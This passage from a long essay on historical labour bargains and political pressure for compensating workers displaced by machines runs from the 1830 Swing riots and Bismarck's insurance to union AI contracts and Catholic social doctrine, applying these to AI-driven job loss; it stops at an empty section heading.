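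The economists therefore used soil type to estimate the machines' effect. Only wheat was profitable to thresh by machine, and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes on heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots, though before 1830 they had been about as unruly as the others. The estimate based on soil implies more than six extra riots for every extra machine, while the simple comparison implies about 0.4. The larger number is hard to take literally. Part of the difference probably arises because newspaper advertisements missed most machines. Of 320 parishes where rioters are known to have attacked a machine, only 36 had advertised any. It seems well established that the machines contributed to the riots, but it is less certain by how much.

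The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest manufacturing towns, where labourers could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers used to keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth regard these comparisons as suggestive, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the sample.

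The army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities commuted. *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier working-paper version of the published article, also reported that farmers in the riot areas adopted technology more slowly for decades. The article's conclusions omit this finding, so it deserves less weight.

The riots also influenced people who already had the vote. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) compared the number of riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies with the results of the 1831 election, which the government fought on parliamentary reform. They found that voters who had seen the violence at first hand were more likely to choose reformers. Lord Grey, the prime minister, had likewise linked reform to unrest when explaining his bill: "The Principal of my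 reform is to prevent the necessity of revolution."

Members of Parliament reacted differently. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied the Commons vote of 22 March 1831, which the bill survived by one vote. They found that unrest in towns had some influence on members, but rural unrest did not. Peaceful agitation and mass support played an important role, and some members backed reform because their counties stood to gain seats. Both findings can be true, since the rural riots could have swayed nearby voters without swaying the politicians who sat in March. Together they suggest that fear was only one of several causes. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a column that compares the Reform Act with other cases, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report that credible threats also led to reform elsewhere in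 nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

The rioters gained little. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate to 813,000 but left about 23 million people without a vote, and most farm labourers did not get one until 1884. The Parliament elected under the 1832 rules tightened poor relief in 1834. Acemoglu and Robinson date the real change from the Reform Acts of 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, though part of the increase paid for the First World War. Few of the threshers can still have been alive when unemployment insurance came in 1911, some eighty years after the riots.

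### Bismarck's insurance laws

Otto von Bismarck first tried to suppress the socialists by force. He blamed them for two attempts on the emperor's life in 1878, though he knew they weren't responsible, and the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, passed a law against them. The law, reproduced as *Anti-Socialist Law (October 21, 1878)* in GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents, let the police dissolve socialist associations and meetings, confiscate their funds and ban their newspapers. The Reichstag renewed it four times, and by the time it lapsed in September 1890, the courts had sentenced about 1,500 people to a total of more than 800 years in prison. But socialists could still stand for parliament as individuals.

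Bismarck then added health insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions for old age and disability in 1889. The health law gave industrial workers medical care and up to 13 weeks of sick pay at no less than half the local wage. This cost the state little, because workers paid two-thirds of the contributions and their employers paid one-third. German men could already vote in national elections, but the Reichstag could not appoint ministers, so voters had no power to dismiss the government that introduced these laws.

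Judged by votes, the laws do not appear to have won workers over. Kersting (2025), in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, measured their effect on elections in Prussia, which held about two-thirds of Germany's population. About 35% of industrial workers there already had health insurance through a factory, guild or mine, so the law expanded coverage more in some constituencies than in others. Kersting compared constituencies over seven elections, allowing for the number of industrial workers in each. Where the law newly covered about an extra 2% of the population, the socialist vote rose by about 1.6 percentage points more between 1881 and 1884, when the party's average gain was about 2 points. Bismarck's allies tended to lose support.

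The first of those gains came before anyone had received a benefit, since the insurance began only in December 1884. Voters seem to have credited the socialists with forcing the government to act. Bismarck had more or less agreed, telling parliament that even the modest progress made so far would not exist without social democracy. Socialist candidates quoted him in their campaigns. Kersting can't show how the socialists would have done without the insurance law, because his method detects only differences between places.

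Repression does not seem to have weakened the socialists in elections either. *The persistent electoral effects of the German Anti-Socialist Laws (1878-1890)*, by Flügel, Haffert and Könneke, maps more than 2,000 bans on socialist associations and publications and finds that the party's vote rose most where repression was most intense. This is weaker evidence than Kersting's, because officials may have concentrated their bans on places where the movement was about to grow.

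Yet some historians call the insurance laws a success, because the socialists became a party of reform and no revolution came before 1918. Kersting finds signs of that shift in the years after the health law, when socialists ran some of the insurance funds and their members of parliament favoured pragmatism over principle. Bismarck failed to win the workers' votes, but he may have helped make their party less dangerous. Either way, the workers kept the insurance, which fits the prediction that a well-organised opposition can extract lasting payments without controlling the government.

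### What majorities do with the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that poor voters will use the vote to redistribute income. The standard argument for this assumption comes from a 1981 model by the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard. In the model, everyone pays the same tax rate and receives the same cash payment. The median voter, who has as many people above her in income as below, decides the rate. A few very high incomes pull the average above the median, so she gets back more than she pays. She limits the rate because higher taxes discourage work and reduce total income.

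Suppose a tax rate of *t* wastes *t*²/2 of average income. The median voter's preferred rate is then one minus the ratio of her income to the average. If she earns 40 and the average is 50, she wants a rate of 20%, at which she pays 8 and receives 9. If her income falls to 30 while the average stays the same, she wants 40%, at which she pays 12 and receives 16. Voters in more unequal societies should therefore demand more redistribution.

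History doesn't follow this neatly. The United States has long been more unequal than Sweden and redistributes less. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, compared countries before and after they became democratic. Tax revenue rose, but inequality after taxes did not fall consistently. It tended to rise where land ownership was very unequal, or where the middle class was not much richer than the poor. Robinson was also a co-author, and the paper qualifies the link he and Acemoglu had drawn in 2000 between the vote and falling inequality.

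Likely reasons are that poorer people vote less often, religion and nationality also influence elections, and the rich can lobby. Majorities may also spend the money on themselves. The median voter in Meltzer and Richard's model wants a payment for everyone near the middle and has no particular reason to want one for a displaced minority. If AI moves income from wages to profits across the economy, median income falls relative to the average, and the model predicts a strong demand for transfers. If AI mostly harms graduates looking for a first job, the median voter has lost nothing and may well like the cheaper services.

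### War and taxes on the rich

The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage think neither democracy nor inequality explains when governments have taxed the rich heavily. For *Taxing the Rich* (2016), they collected top income and inheritance tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries. Extending the vote did little by itself to raise these rates. The sharpest increases came with the two world wars, and those in the first were much larger in countries that raised mass armies. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and reached 94% in 1944.

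They argue that people see higher taxes on the rich as fair when the state has given the rich an unfair advantage that a tax can offset. Conscription sent mostly young and poor men to fight while owners of capital stayed at home and often profited from war orders. Unions and left-wing parties demanded that governments conscript wealth as well as men, and opponents found this hard to answer. After 1945, armies relied more on precise weapons than on large numbers of soldiers, and the argument weakened as memories of mass service faded.

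Scheve and Stasavage argue that governments' need for money to fight wars explains why taxes rose, but not why they rose most at the top. A harder problem for their account is that the First World War also brought revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the coming of full democracy in Sweden in 1918 and in Germany in 1919 to the unrest that followed the war. The political scientists Magnus Rasmussen and Carl Henrik Knutsen trace many social reforms of those years to elites' fear of Bolshevism. With only two wars on that scale, it's difficult to separate the effect of gratitude to soldiers from the effect of fear of them. Sweden, which fought in neither war, also ended up with very high top tax rates, so mass war can't be the only route to them.

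### Whether these forces would work under AI

The labourers of 1830 lost the same work in the same season, lived in the same villages and mostly had no other winter job within reach. Today's young graduates are scattered across cities and have no shared workplace. Many find other work, even if it pays less, and other work seems to have kept the parishes near industrial towns quieter. Caprettini and Voth draw a similar contrast with recent technologies, which displaced people gradually and often created skilled jobs, but they warn that the calm is not inevitable. If AI could do nearly all office work within a few years, many more people would lose their jobs at once and have no other work to turn to, like the labourers in the remote parishes. They would still have to organise, which the model assumes they would do.

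The threat of unrest also wins compensation only if force would cost more than paying, and automation could reduce the cost of force. In the earlier example, cutting that cost from 700 to 500 was enough to replace a concession with repression. Governments that use force have always risked soldiers refusing orders. In 1918 and 1919 the German elite conceded democracy while army units were in revolt. Armed machines would not mutiny unless somebody had designed them to refuse such orders, and software that identifies organisers early would make uprisings rarer. No large country can yet be policed without people, and repression may backfire at elections, as it seems to have done under Bismarck. But a government with automated forces would have less to fear from losing those elections, and without conscripts nobody could repeat the wartime argument that conscription justified taxing wealth.

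Most people whom AI might displace in rich democracies can already vote. The record suggests that voting gives them considerable influence even without a threat of unrest. Governments have paid public pensions for decades without facing a revolution, and the US Senate passed the pandemic benefits of 2020 unanimously. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that excluding people from politics becomes harder once they have their own parties. But this evidence all comes from states that still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, and often as soldiers. Acemoglu and Robinson also acknowledge that rich people can gain influence through lobbying or bribery even when everyone has an equal vote. So the more immediate danger for displaced workers is probably that they will keep the vote but fail to win enough support for compensation, much as Trade Adjustment Assistance shrank even though its beneficiaries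 could vote.

Voters have some power over the physical things AI needs. On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures in ten American states proposed restrictions on building data centers, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centers lost all but one of these votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The weavers lacked this kind of power. It requires no violence, and it doesn't depend on anybody's labour, so automation can't remove it the way power looms removed the weavers' leverage.

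The voters were not asking for compensation for lost jobs, though. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists their concerns as electricity costs, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. A ban also raises no money. To get any, a town would have to accept a data center in exchange for payment, and the payment would go to people who live near the site, while displaced workers might live anywhere. Companies can look for a more willing town or build abroad, and state legislatures can often overrule local restrictions.

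Texas came closer to an argument about who pays. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which one research group projects will cost about $3.3 billion (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A local organiser told Ruddock that rural voters had connected the closure of their schools with the billions going to data centers. This resembles the wartime case that Scheve and Stasavage describe, because voters can point to an advantage that the state gave the owners. Ending the exemption would bring in revenue, but the legislature would still have to decide whether displaced workers got any of it.

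## Labour movements and bargains over machines

Organised workers can put pressure on employers by stopping work, without waiting for an election or risking a riot. For two centuries, labour movements have disagreed about whether to use that power to keep machines out or to win compensation for accepting them.

The Luddites smashed knitting frames and cloth-finishing machines in northern England and the Midlands from 1811. The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in 1952 that many of them were negotiating over wages, despite their reputation for hating technology. He called this "collective bargaining by riot". Nottinghamshire's stocking-knitters had worked on frames for generations. They could not legally strike, so they broke the frames of employers who cut their rates.

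Karl Marx thought workers should direct their anger at how owners used machines, not at the machines themselves. In *Capital* (1867) he argued that employers used machinery to defeat strikes, and that it kept refilling a "reserve army" of unemployed people who held down everyone's wages. He supported laws limiting working hours, but he told trade unionists in 1865 that they were fighting the effects of the system rather than its causes. Some of his German followers were more doubtful about unions, including Rosa Luxemburg, who compared their work to the labour of Sisyphus because capitalism would keep undoing whatever they won. If she was right, workers who accepted a machine in exchange for money would lose that gain when the next machine arrived.

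Eduard Bernstein, a German socialist who had been close to Friedrich Engels, checked these expectations against the statistics. In an 1899 book he pointed out that the number of property owners was growing, the middle classes were surviving, and economic crises were not getting worse. He argued that if capitalism was not about to collapse, shorter hours and better pay were worth having for their own sake. His party condemned this "revisionism" in 1903, though some of its members were already running Bismarck's insurance funds.

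Swedish unions took the argument furthest. Sweden depended on exports, so union leaders accepted that firms had to modernise and that some would close. In return, they expected the state to keep unemployment low and help people into new jobs. They wanted to protect workers' incomes rather than their existing jobs.

### Does a strong labour movement produce a generous welfare state?

The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi drew on this experience to build power resources theory, which holds that welfare states are generous where unions and left parties are strong. Capital gives owners influence even when they act alone, but workers rely mostly on their numbers, which count for little until they organise. They can then put pressure on employers through unions and use parties to win benefits in parliament that the market would not provide.

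Researchers usually test the theory with the share of employees in unions and the left's share of votes and cabinet seats. In 1989 Korpi compared sickness insurance in 18 rich countries from 1930 onwards and found that rights to benefit grew more where the left had been in government. Evelyne Huber and John Stephens, in *Development and Crisis of the Welfare State* (2001), added up each party family's cabinet seats year by year from 1946, because welfare programmes take decades to build. Countries with long periods of left government had more redistribution and larger public services. Those with long periods of Christian democratic government also had high spending, but more of it was on cash benefits.

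The theory has trouble explaining how the left got its laws passed. Manow (2008), in *Electoral rules, class coalitions and welfare state regimes*, points out that social democrats very rarely won an electoral majority alone. Even Sweden's party did so only once after the war, in 1968. The left usually needed allies, and Esping-Andersen himself thought the structure of those alliances mattered more than the strength of any one class.

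Iversen and Soskice, in *Distribution and Redistribution*, accept that left governments and unions matter but say the theory does not explain why they are strong in some countries and weak in others. They trace the difference to electoral rules and to how firms and trades were organised before mass democracy. Countries that spend heavily on welfare are no poorer than those that spend much less, so Iversen and Soskice also ask why capitalists kept investing in the high-spending countries if workers had forced large welfare states on them.

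That objection weakens the claim that labour simply defeated capital, but a union can also have power because employers need its cooperation. In the three bargains below, employers paid for that cooperation and kept paying for about as long as they needed it.

### The West Coast docks

In the 1950s, dockers on the American Pacific coast worked under rules that slowed cargo handling. If cargo arrived on a pallet, they had to take it off, set it down on the pier and load it onto another pallet before it could go aboard. Each hatch had eight men in the hold, and commonly four rested while the other four worked. The rules limited many loads to 2,100 pounds. The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union had won most of these rules after a long strike in 1934, and it could close every major port on the coast if employers ignored them.

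Employers therefore needed the union to give up the rules and keep its members at work during the changes. The union had reasons to agree. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) reports that its leaders saw that high handling costs were sending coastal cargo to trucks and railways, and feared that the government would impose worse terms. In 1957 they decided informally to let employers "buy out the property rights" that dockers held in their work rules. The handloom weavers had been offered no payment for a similar right, which they lost when Parliament repealed the apprenticeship laws.

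Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. In return, they could bring in machines, end double handling and cut the minimum number of men in the hold to four, although heavier manual work still required more. If a local union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of the annual payment.

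Part of the money guaranteed dockers a minimum weekly income if machines reduced their hours. The guarantee did not cover hours lost to a fall in trade. The two causes were probably easier to tell apart than in a Trade Adjustment Assistance claim, because both sides could see how much cargo was moving. Most of the rest of the money encouraged older men to leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) records that a man with 25 years' service received $7,920 on top of his pension if he retired at 65, or $220 a month for three years if he left between 62 and 65. Employers also promised not to lay off any fully registered man because of higher productivity.

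All of this applied only to fully registered men. The fund paid nothing to probationary workers and casual labourers, who had a weaker claim on the remaining work, or to people who might have become dockers later. Between 1958 and 1975 the union's workforce in the ports fell from 16,428 to 11,401, mainly because employers and the union restricted recruitment. Those five thousand missing jobs resemble the entry-level jobs that employers are not filling today.

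Trade grew so quickly that the income guarantee paid out nothing in its first five years. In 1966 the parties shared the unused $13 million among the registered men, about $1,223 each, and wrote a new agreement without the guarantee. Employers promised another $34.5 million over five years and raised the retirement payment to $13,000. A man lost $83.33 for every month he worked after qualifying for the payment.

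The timing was unlucky, because shipping containers then sharply reduced the demand for dockers. In 1971 about 15,000 of them began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. It closed the ports for a total of 134 days, interrupted by an injunction that President Nixon obtained. The bureau's earlier *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (1974) describes a settlement that guaranteed fully registered men at least 36 hours' pay a week and probationary men 18. To help finance this, employers agreed to a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked near the ports. A federal judge ruled the tax illegal within months, but the pay guarantee survived.

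Dockers received a small part of what the machines saved. Keesling reports that cargo handled per hour of work rose to 5.6 times its 1960 level by 1977, and puts the total saving in labour costs at about $4.1 billion. The two mechanization funds and the later guarantee committed employers to a little over $100 million in the same period, less than 3% of the saving. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the employers because it assumes that the same cargo would have come through the ports at the old costs, and it leaves out the price of the cranes. Hourly labour costs also nearly quadrupled while consumer prices roughly doubled, so dockers who kept their jobs received far more through their wages than through the funds. According to Air Freight News, Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, judged in 1979 that dockers had accepted the new methods partly because the work became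 easier.

### Coal

John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers of America, made a bolder bargain with less protection for those who lost their jobs. Coal was losing customers to oil. According to John David in the *West Virginia Encyclopedia*, Lewis decided in the late 1940s to encourage mechanization and accept an industry with fewer miners on higher wages. The large coal companies needed him to accept the machines, and they needed the strikes that had repeatedly stopped production to end. In 1950 they agreed to give the union a share of the proceeds.

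Much of that share came as a royalty on each ton of coal, which paid for miners' health care and pensions. Lewis first won the royalty in 1946, when President Truman seized the mines during a dispute and the government conceded 5 cents a ton. Southern Exposure's *The Rise and Fall of the UMW Fund* reports that it rose to 40 cents by 1952. Doctors from the fund went into the Appalachian hills to look for injured miners, some of whom had not left their beds for years. By the end of 1955, the fund had provided rehabilitation for 97,000 disabled men, about 27,000 of whom returned to some kind of work. It also built ten hospitals.

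A royalty on tonnage is attractive when machines are replacing people, because a ton dug by machine pays as much as a ton dug by hand. But the fund's income also depends on demand for the product. Coal production fell in the late 1950s, and the rate stayed at 40 cents a ton. The royalty was also hard to collect from small mines. In *Mearns v. Lewis* (1959), the fund's trustees had won $28,083 from a mine owner who said union negotiators had told him the written contract was only a formality.

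The number of union miners fell from 400,000 in 1945 to about 90,000 in the early 1960s. As money ran short, the fund's trustees tightened the rules on who could use it. On a single day in 1960, they cancelled the health cards of 35,000 miners who had been out of work for more than a year. Thousands of widows and other dependants lost theirs as well. Two years later the trustees put the hospitals up for sale. The fund thus withdrew its help from displaced miners, while working miners kept their cover.

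Even the retired miners' claim was less secure than they believed. By the early 1990s more than 100,000 retired miners and dependants risked losing their health care, according to a Justice Department brief, and in 1992 Congress passed a law to make coal companies pay for it. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a company that had left the industry decades earlier did not have to pay. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in his dissent that the truce in the coalfields had depended more on "the value of a handshake" than on written terms.

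### Sweden's Rehn-Meidner model

Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, economists at the Swedish trade union confederation LO, presented their plan in 1951. It followed the same principle as the docks agreement but covered a whole economy, and the government would find new work for people who lost their jobs.

The plan began with equal pay for equal work, regardless of what each firm could afford. Suppose one firm produces 90 per worker and pays 80, while a more efficient one produces 130 and pays 110. If unions and employers agree on a common wage of 95, the weaker firm loses 5 per worker and has to modernise or close. The stronger firm's profit rises from 20 to 35 per worker, which gives it the means and the incentive to expand. If the weaker firm closes, the government retrains its workers and pays them to move. It also keeps spending tight so that employers competing for staff do not drive up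 prices.

Employers needed restraint from the unions that could have demanded the most. In the example, the efficient firm's workers give up 15 each. According to Edin and Topel's *Wage Policy and Restructuring* (1997), employers asked for central bargaining before LO wanted it, because separate unions kept trying to outdo one another's settlements. LO signed the first central agreement reluctantly in 1952 and only later came to see it as a way to equalise pay. This fits Iversen and Soskice's view that employers helped create some of the institutions that made labour strong.

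Erixon (2010), in *The Rehn-Meidner Model in Sweden*, dates the model's golden age from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. Edin and Topel report that pay differences between the industries covered by central agreements fell by 66% from 1965 to 1972. Low-wage industries shrank, better-paying ones hired the displaced workers, and unemployment stayed near 2%.

The retraining schemes may not deserve the credit. Edin and Topel conclude that they had little effect on unemployment because they were small compared with the number of people changing industries. If so, displaced Swedes found work mainly because other employers wanted them. A country that copied the training programmes for workers displaced by AI might have no growing industries to train them for.

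Economists also disagree about who gained most. *Functionality, Limits and Contradictions of Active Labor Market Policies*, a study of twentieth-century Sweden, calls Swedish capital the model's true final beneficiary, since workers bore the disruption of changing jobs for the sake of competitiveness. But Erixon (2013) notes that profits took a significantly smaller share of income during those years, though he does not think the model was the main cause. Both claims could be true if the large exporters did well while weaker firms were forced out of business.

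The bargain broke down when some employers no longer needed it. By the early 1980s the engineering companies, including Volvo and Saab, complained that central agreements kept them from paying enough to recruit skilled workers. In 1983 they negotiated separately with the metalworkers' union, and other industries followed.

### The attempt to claim the owners' share

When Swedish unions restrained wages, the money that workers in the most profitable firms gave up had always gone to shareholders. Meidner proposed to recover it through share ownership, and LO's congress adopted his plan in 1976. Larger companies would issue new shares worth 20% of their profits every year and give them to "wage-earner funds" controlled by the unions. The profits would stay in the company, so investment would not suffer, and no individual worker would receive a dividend.

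A company that made a profit of 10% on its capital would hand the funds shares worth 2% of its value each year. If its owners put in no new money, the funds would own 1 − 1/1.02ⁿ of the company after *n* years. Their stake would pass 50% after 35 years, or after about 18 years if the profit were 20%. Unions would thus have taken over most of Swedish industry within a few decades, beginning with the most profitable companies.

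The Social Democrats lost the election that September after 44 years in office almost without a break. The proposed funds were one reason, though nuclear power was probably at least as important. The party spent several years weakening the plan, and tens of thousands of business owners and their supporters marched against it in Stockholm in October 1983. That December, parliament passed a law creating five regional funds, which bought shares on the stock market with money from a tax on high profits and a small payroll levy. Each could hold no more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, so even all five together could not hold a majority. Payments into the funds stopped after 1990. A centre-right government then abolished them and put much of the money into research foundations.

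*The Erosion of the Rehn-Meidner Model*, a set of course notes from Carleton College, lists the funds with strikes and demands for a say in management as signs of a labour militancy that employers had the resources to resist. LO could offer wage restraint in return, since its members would accept it more readily if the extra profits did not go to shareholders. But owners would eventually have lost control of their companies, and none needed wage restraint enough to accept that. The plan also gave workers little reason to fight for it, because a typical union member would have received no money from it. Meidner's calculation still shows how quickly modest annual transfers of shares can add up. A version with non-voting shares that paid dividends to workers would have threatened the owners less and given workers a direct benefit.

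### What unions have won on AI so far

A union that agrees to new machines can get no more in return than its refusal would cost the employer. Suppose software would save a company 100 a year and a strike would cost it 40 in lost sales and delay. The company will pay up to 40 for an agreement. If the software can already do most of the strikers' work, a strike might cost only 5, and the company has no reason to pay more than that, even though it still saves 100 a year.

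Most office workers have no union to bargain for them. About 10% of American employees belong to one, and about 6% of those in the private sector. Membership is below 2% in American finance and in professional and technical services, and around 4% among American employees under 25. In Britain, a little over a fifth of employees are members. In Sweden, about two-thirds are, and white-collar workers are now more likely to join than manual workers, so a bargain over office automation is at least conceivable there.

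Where American unions are strong, they have won terms on AI since 2023:

| Workers | How they got the agreement | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television writers, 2023 | 148-day strike | Studios may not treat AI output as a writer's work or make writers use AI, and must disclose AI-generated material they hand over |
| Film and television actors, 2023 | 118-day strike | Consent and pay for digital replicas |
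| Las Vegas hotel and casino workers, 2023 | Threat of a strike | Advance notice of new technology, and $2,000 per year of service for workers who lose their jobs to it |
| East and Gulf Coast dockers, 2025 | Three-day strike in October 2024 | No fully automated equipment, and extra jobs where employers add partly automated cranes |
| Video game performers, 2025 | Strike of nearly a year | Consent for replicas, which performers can suspend during a strike |

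Most of these terms control how employers use AI but do not compensate the workers it displaces. A studio can follow the writers' contract in full and still order fewer scripts. The clearest case of compensation is the casino workers' severance pay, worth $30,000 to someone with fifteen years' service. It probably helped that most of the union's members clean rooms, cook or serve food. Hotels can't yet do without these workers, so they could demand protection for front-desk colleagues, whose work is easier to automate.

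The video game clause addresses the threat to strikes by preventing a company from producing new dialogue in the voices of the people who have walked out. It offers no protection against a synthetic voice that imitates nobody in particular, which will presumably become the cheaper choice.

Unions can enforce contract terms on AI when those terms are specific. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that the news company Politico had broken its union contract by introducing AI tools without the notice and human oversight it had promised. But such a ruling can only delay a tool or change how the company uses it, unless the contract also specifies compensation for lost jobs.

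### Before displacement or after it?

One reading of this history is that workers must bargain early. The dockers decided to sell their work rules in 1957, before containers had transformed the ports, and the writers struck in 2023, when AI could not yet produce a script that a studio would film. The weavers had nothing left to bargain with by the time power looms were common. If the faster AI forecasts are right, many office workers have perhaps a year or two in which a strike would still hurt their employers.

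The opposing view is that automation usually makes employers depend even more on some of the remaining workers. A few crane operators at a modern port can stop as much cargo as thousands of workers once could. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* describes a West Coast contract, running to 2008, in which some 10,500 union members agreed to allow new technology. They kept health benefits worth $42,000 a year each, and the top pension rose from $39,900 to $63,000 a year. During a 2019 dispute over an automated terminal in Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) still cited the 1960 agreement as a precedent.

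The evidence supports the second view as a description of who keeps power, but it gives displaced workers little comfort. On the docks, and for a while in the mines, workers who still had jobs kept their bargaining power and used it mostly for themselves. The unemployed miners who lost their health cards could not strike to get them back. The advice to bargain early is therefore sound for anyone likely to be displaced.

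Employers might still need nurses and data center electricians under AI, and these workers could in principle strike on behalf of displaced office staff. American law has banned most sympathy strikes since 1947, but Swedish law allows them. When mechanics at Tesla's Swedish workshops walked out in October 2023, dockers refused to unload the company's cars and postal workers stopped delivering its number plates. Two years later Tesla still had not signed a union contract. The earlier success of LO, the Swedish union confederation, depended less on sympathy strikes than on having members in both shrinking and growing industries, which gave its leaders a reason to look after people moving between them.

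Graduates who have never found a first job have the least bargaining power, since they have no work to withhold and usually no union. A union could bargain for them by getting employers to agree to keep hiring trainees, much as the East Coast dockers tied new cranes to extra jobs. But the agreement would bind only companies with union contracts, and few of the firms now cutting back on junior programmers and analysts have one.

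## Catholic social doctrine and religious parties

Unions bargain mainly for their own members. The Catholic parties that formed in much of continental Europe from about 1870 brought together miners, farmers, shopkeepers and factory owners, and had to find terms that all of them could accept. Their supporters shared a church and, from 1891, a papal text on what employers and the state owed to workers. After 1945 their successors, the Christian democrats, governed West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands for decades.

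### What Leo XIII taught

In *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a papal letter to bishops) of May 1891, Leo XIII blamed the misery of industrial workers partly on the abolition of the guilds. Nothing had replaced them, and workers faced their employers "isolated and helpless". He rejected the socialist remedy of common ownership. He argued that a worker who buys land with his saved wages has only changed their form, so a state that takes the land takes his pay. He wanted the law to help as many people as possible become owners.

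Owners also had a duty to give to the poor out of what remained once they had provided decently for their families. But except in extreme cases, Leo called this a duty of charity, which human law does not enforce, and he thought it unjust for a state to tax owners more than was fair. That part of the letter therefore offered little to a displaced worker.

The passage on wages was more radical. Employers held that any wage was fair if both sides had freely agreed to it. Leo replied that labour is personal, so a man might in principle sell it for as little as he liked, but it is also necessary, because he has no other way to stay alive. Since he has a duty to stay alive, he cannot freely agree to a wage he can't live on. For Leo, a just wage had to be at least enough to support a "frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", and a man who took less out of need was a victim of force. Parliament had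 used the reasoning Leo rejected to refuse the handloom weavers a minimum wage. Leo wanted boards or associations to settle such questions where possible, with the state intervening if necessary.

Leo also held that workers had a natural right to form associations, which no state could justly abolish. He wanted Catholics to found their own because he believed that secret leaders hostile to religion controlled many of the existing unions. The associations should try to keep their members in steady work and build up a fund for accidents, sickness, old age and distress. The state had to step in when a class suffered harm that nothing else could prevent, but only as far as the remedy required. The poor had the first claim on its help because the rich could protect themselves.

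Pope Leo XIII put the authority of the papacy behind positions that some bishops already held and many wealthy Catholics disliked. Wilhelm Emmanuel von Ketteler, the bishop of Mainz, published a book on the labour question in 1864 that proposed worker-owned cooperatives. By 1869 he was calling for higher wages, shorter hours and limits on child labour. In 1887 Cardinal James Gibbons of Baltimore persuaded the Vatican not to condemn the Knights of Labor, then the largest American union, and in 1889 Cardinal Henry Manning helped to settle the London dock strike.

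Pope Pius XI extended the doctrine forty years later, during the Depression. His encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931) gave the classic statement of subsidiarity, the principle that a larger body should act only where smaller ones, such as families and associations, cannot. He argued that individualism had destroyed the old associations that stood between the citizen and the state, and that the state was now overwhelmed by the tasks they used to perform. He wanted the state to hand back the lesser tasks and concentrate on what it alone could do.

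Politicians have often quoted the first half of the subsidiarity principle against public spending and left out the second. Families and parishes could hardly replace the wages lost if AI displaced a large part of the workforce, so the principle offers little support for refusing public compensation. It better supports letting unions, charities or towns deliver the help.

Pius XI said a little more than Leo about people whose work disappears. He wrote that when a business could no longer carry on, those involved had to consider whether to care for its workers "in some other way". He recommended giving employees a share in ownership, management or profits. He also denied that St Paul's rule that anyone unwilling to work should not eat made labour the only title to an income. That point would matter a good deal in an economy that needed less labour. But most of the doctrine concerns what an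 employer owes an employee, and a person without an employer has to rely on mutual-aid funds, the charity of neighbours and, as a last resort, the state.

### Parties that nobody had planned

Leo's letter had no force in parliaments, and the Catholic parties that eventually acted on it had formed for a different reason, mostly before he wrote it. In the late nineteenth century, liberal governments were taking over schools, marriage and poor relief from the church, and Catholics organised to stop them. Muller notes in *Making Muslim Democracies* that the early Catholic parties were narrow interest groups that did not aim to reconcile Catholics to democracy.

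Kalyvas (1998), in *From Pulpit to Party*, argues that religious parties resulted from choices by people who did not want them. Bishops feared that lay politicians would claim to speak for Catholics, and conservative politicians did not want to depend on priests. But the bishops needed votes against the anticlerical laws and the conservatives needed an organisation that could reach ordinary voters, so they formed alliances that they expected to be temporary. The alliances won elections, and the activists who had done the organising then had a following of their own. Neither the bishops nor the old conservatives could remove them. Kalyvas's earlier book, *The Rise of Christian Democracy in Europe*, also stresses consequences that the actors did not intend and could not reverse.

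In 1879 a Liberal government in Belgium took religious instruction out of the normal timetable of public primary schools. The bishops refused the sacraments to teachers who stayed and to parents who kept their children there, and Catholics built a rival school system within a few years. The Catholic party won the 1884 election and governed alone until the First World War. In Germany, Bismarck's campaign against the church in the 1870s similarly strengthened the new Catholic Centre Party. By 1887 the party was independent enough to ignore Leo XIII's request to support Bismarck's army bill.

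Catholic parties had rallied Catholics of every class to defend the church. Once that conflict had eased and more workers had the vote, the parties had to decide what to do about wages and insurance, on which their supporters disagreed. In Belgium, the priest Adolf Daens based a Christian workers' party on *Rerum Novarum* and won a seat in parliament in 1894. The Catholic party's conservative leaders fought him, and his bishop eventually barred him from saying Mass. But over the following decades, the Catholic party gave workers, farmers and the middle class their own recognised organisations within it. In Germany, the People's Association for Catholic Germany, founded in 1890, did similar groundwork by teaching social policy through pamphlets and evening courses. It had about 800,000 members by 1914.

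### Settling the quarrel inside the party

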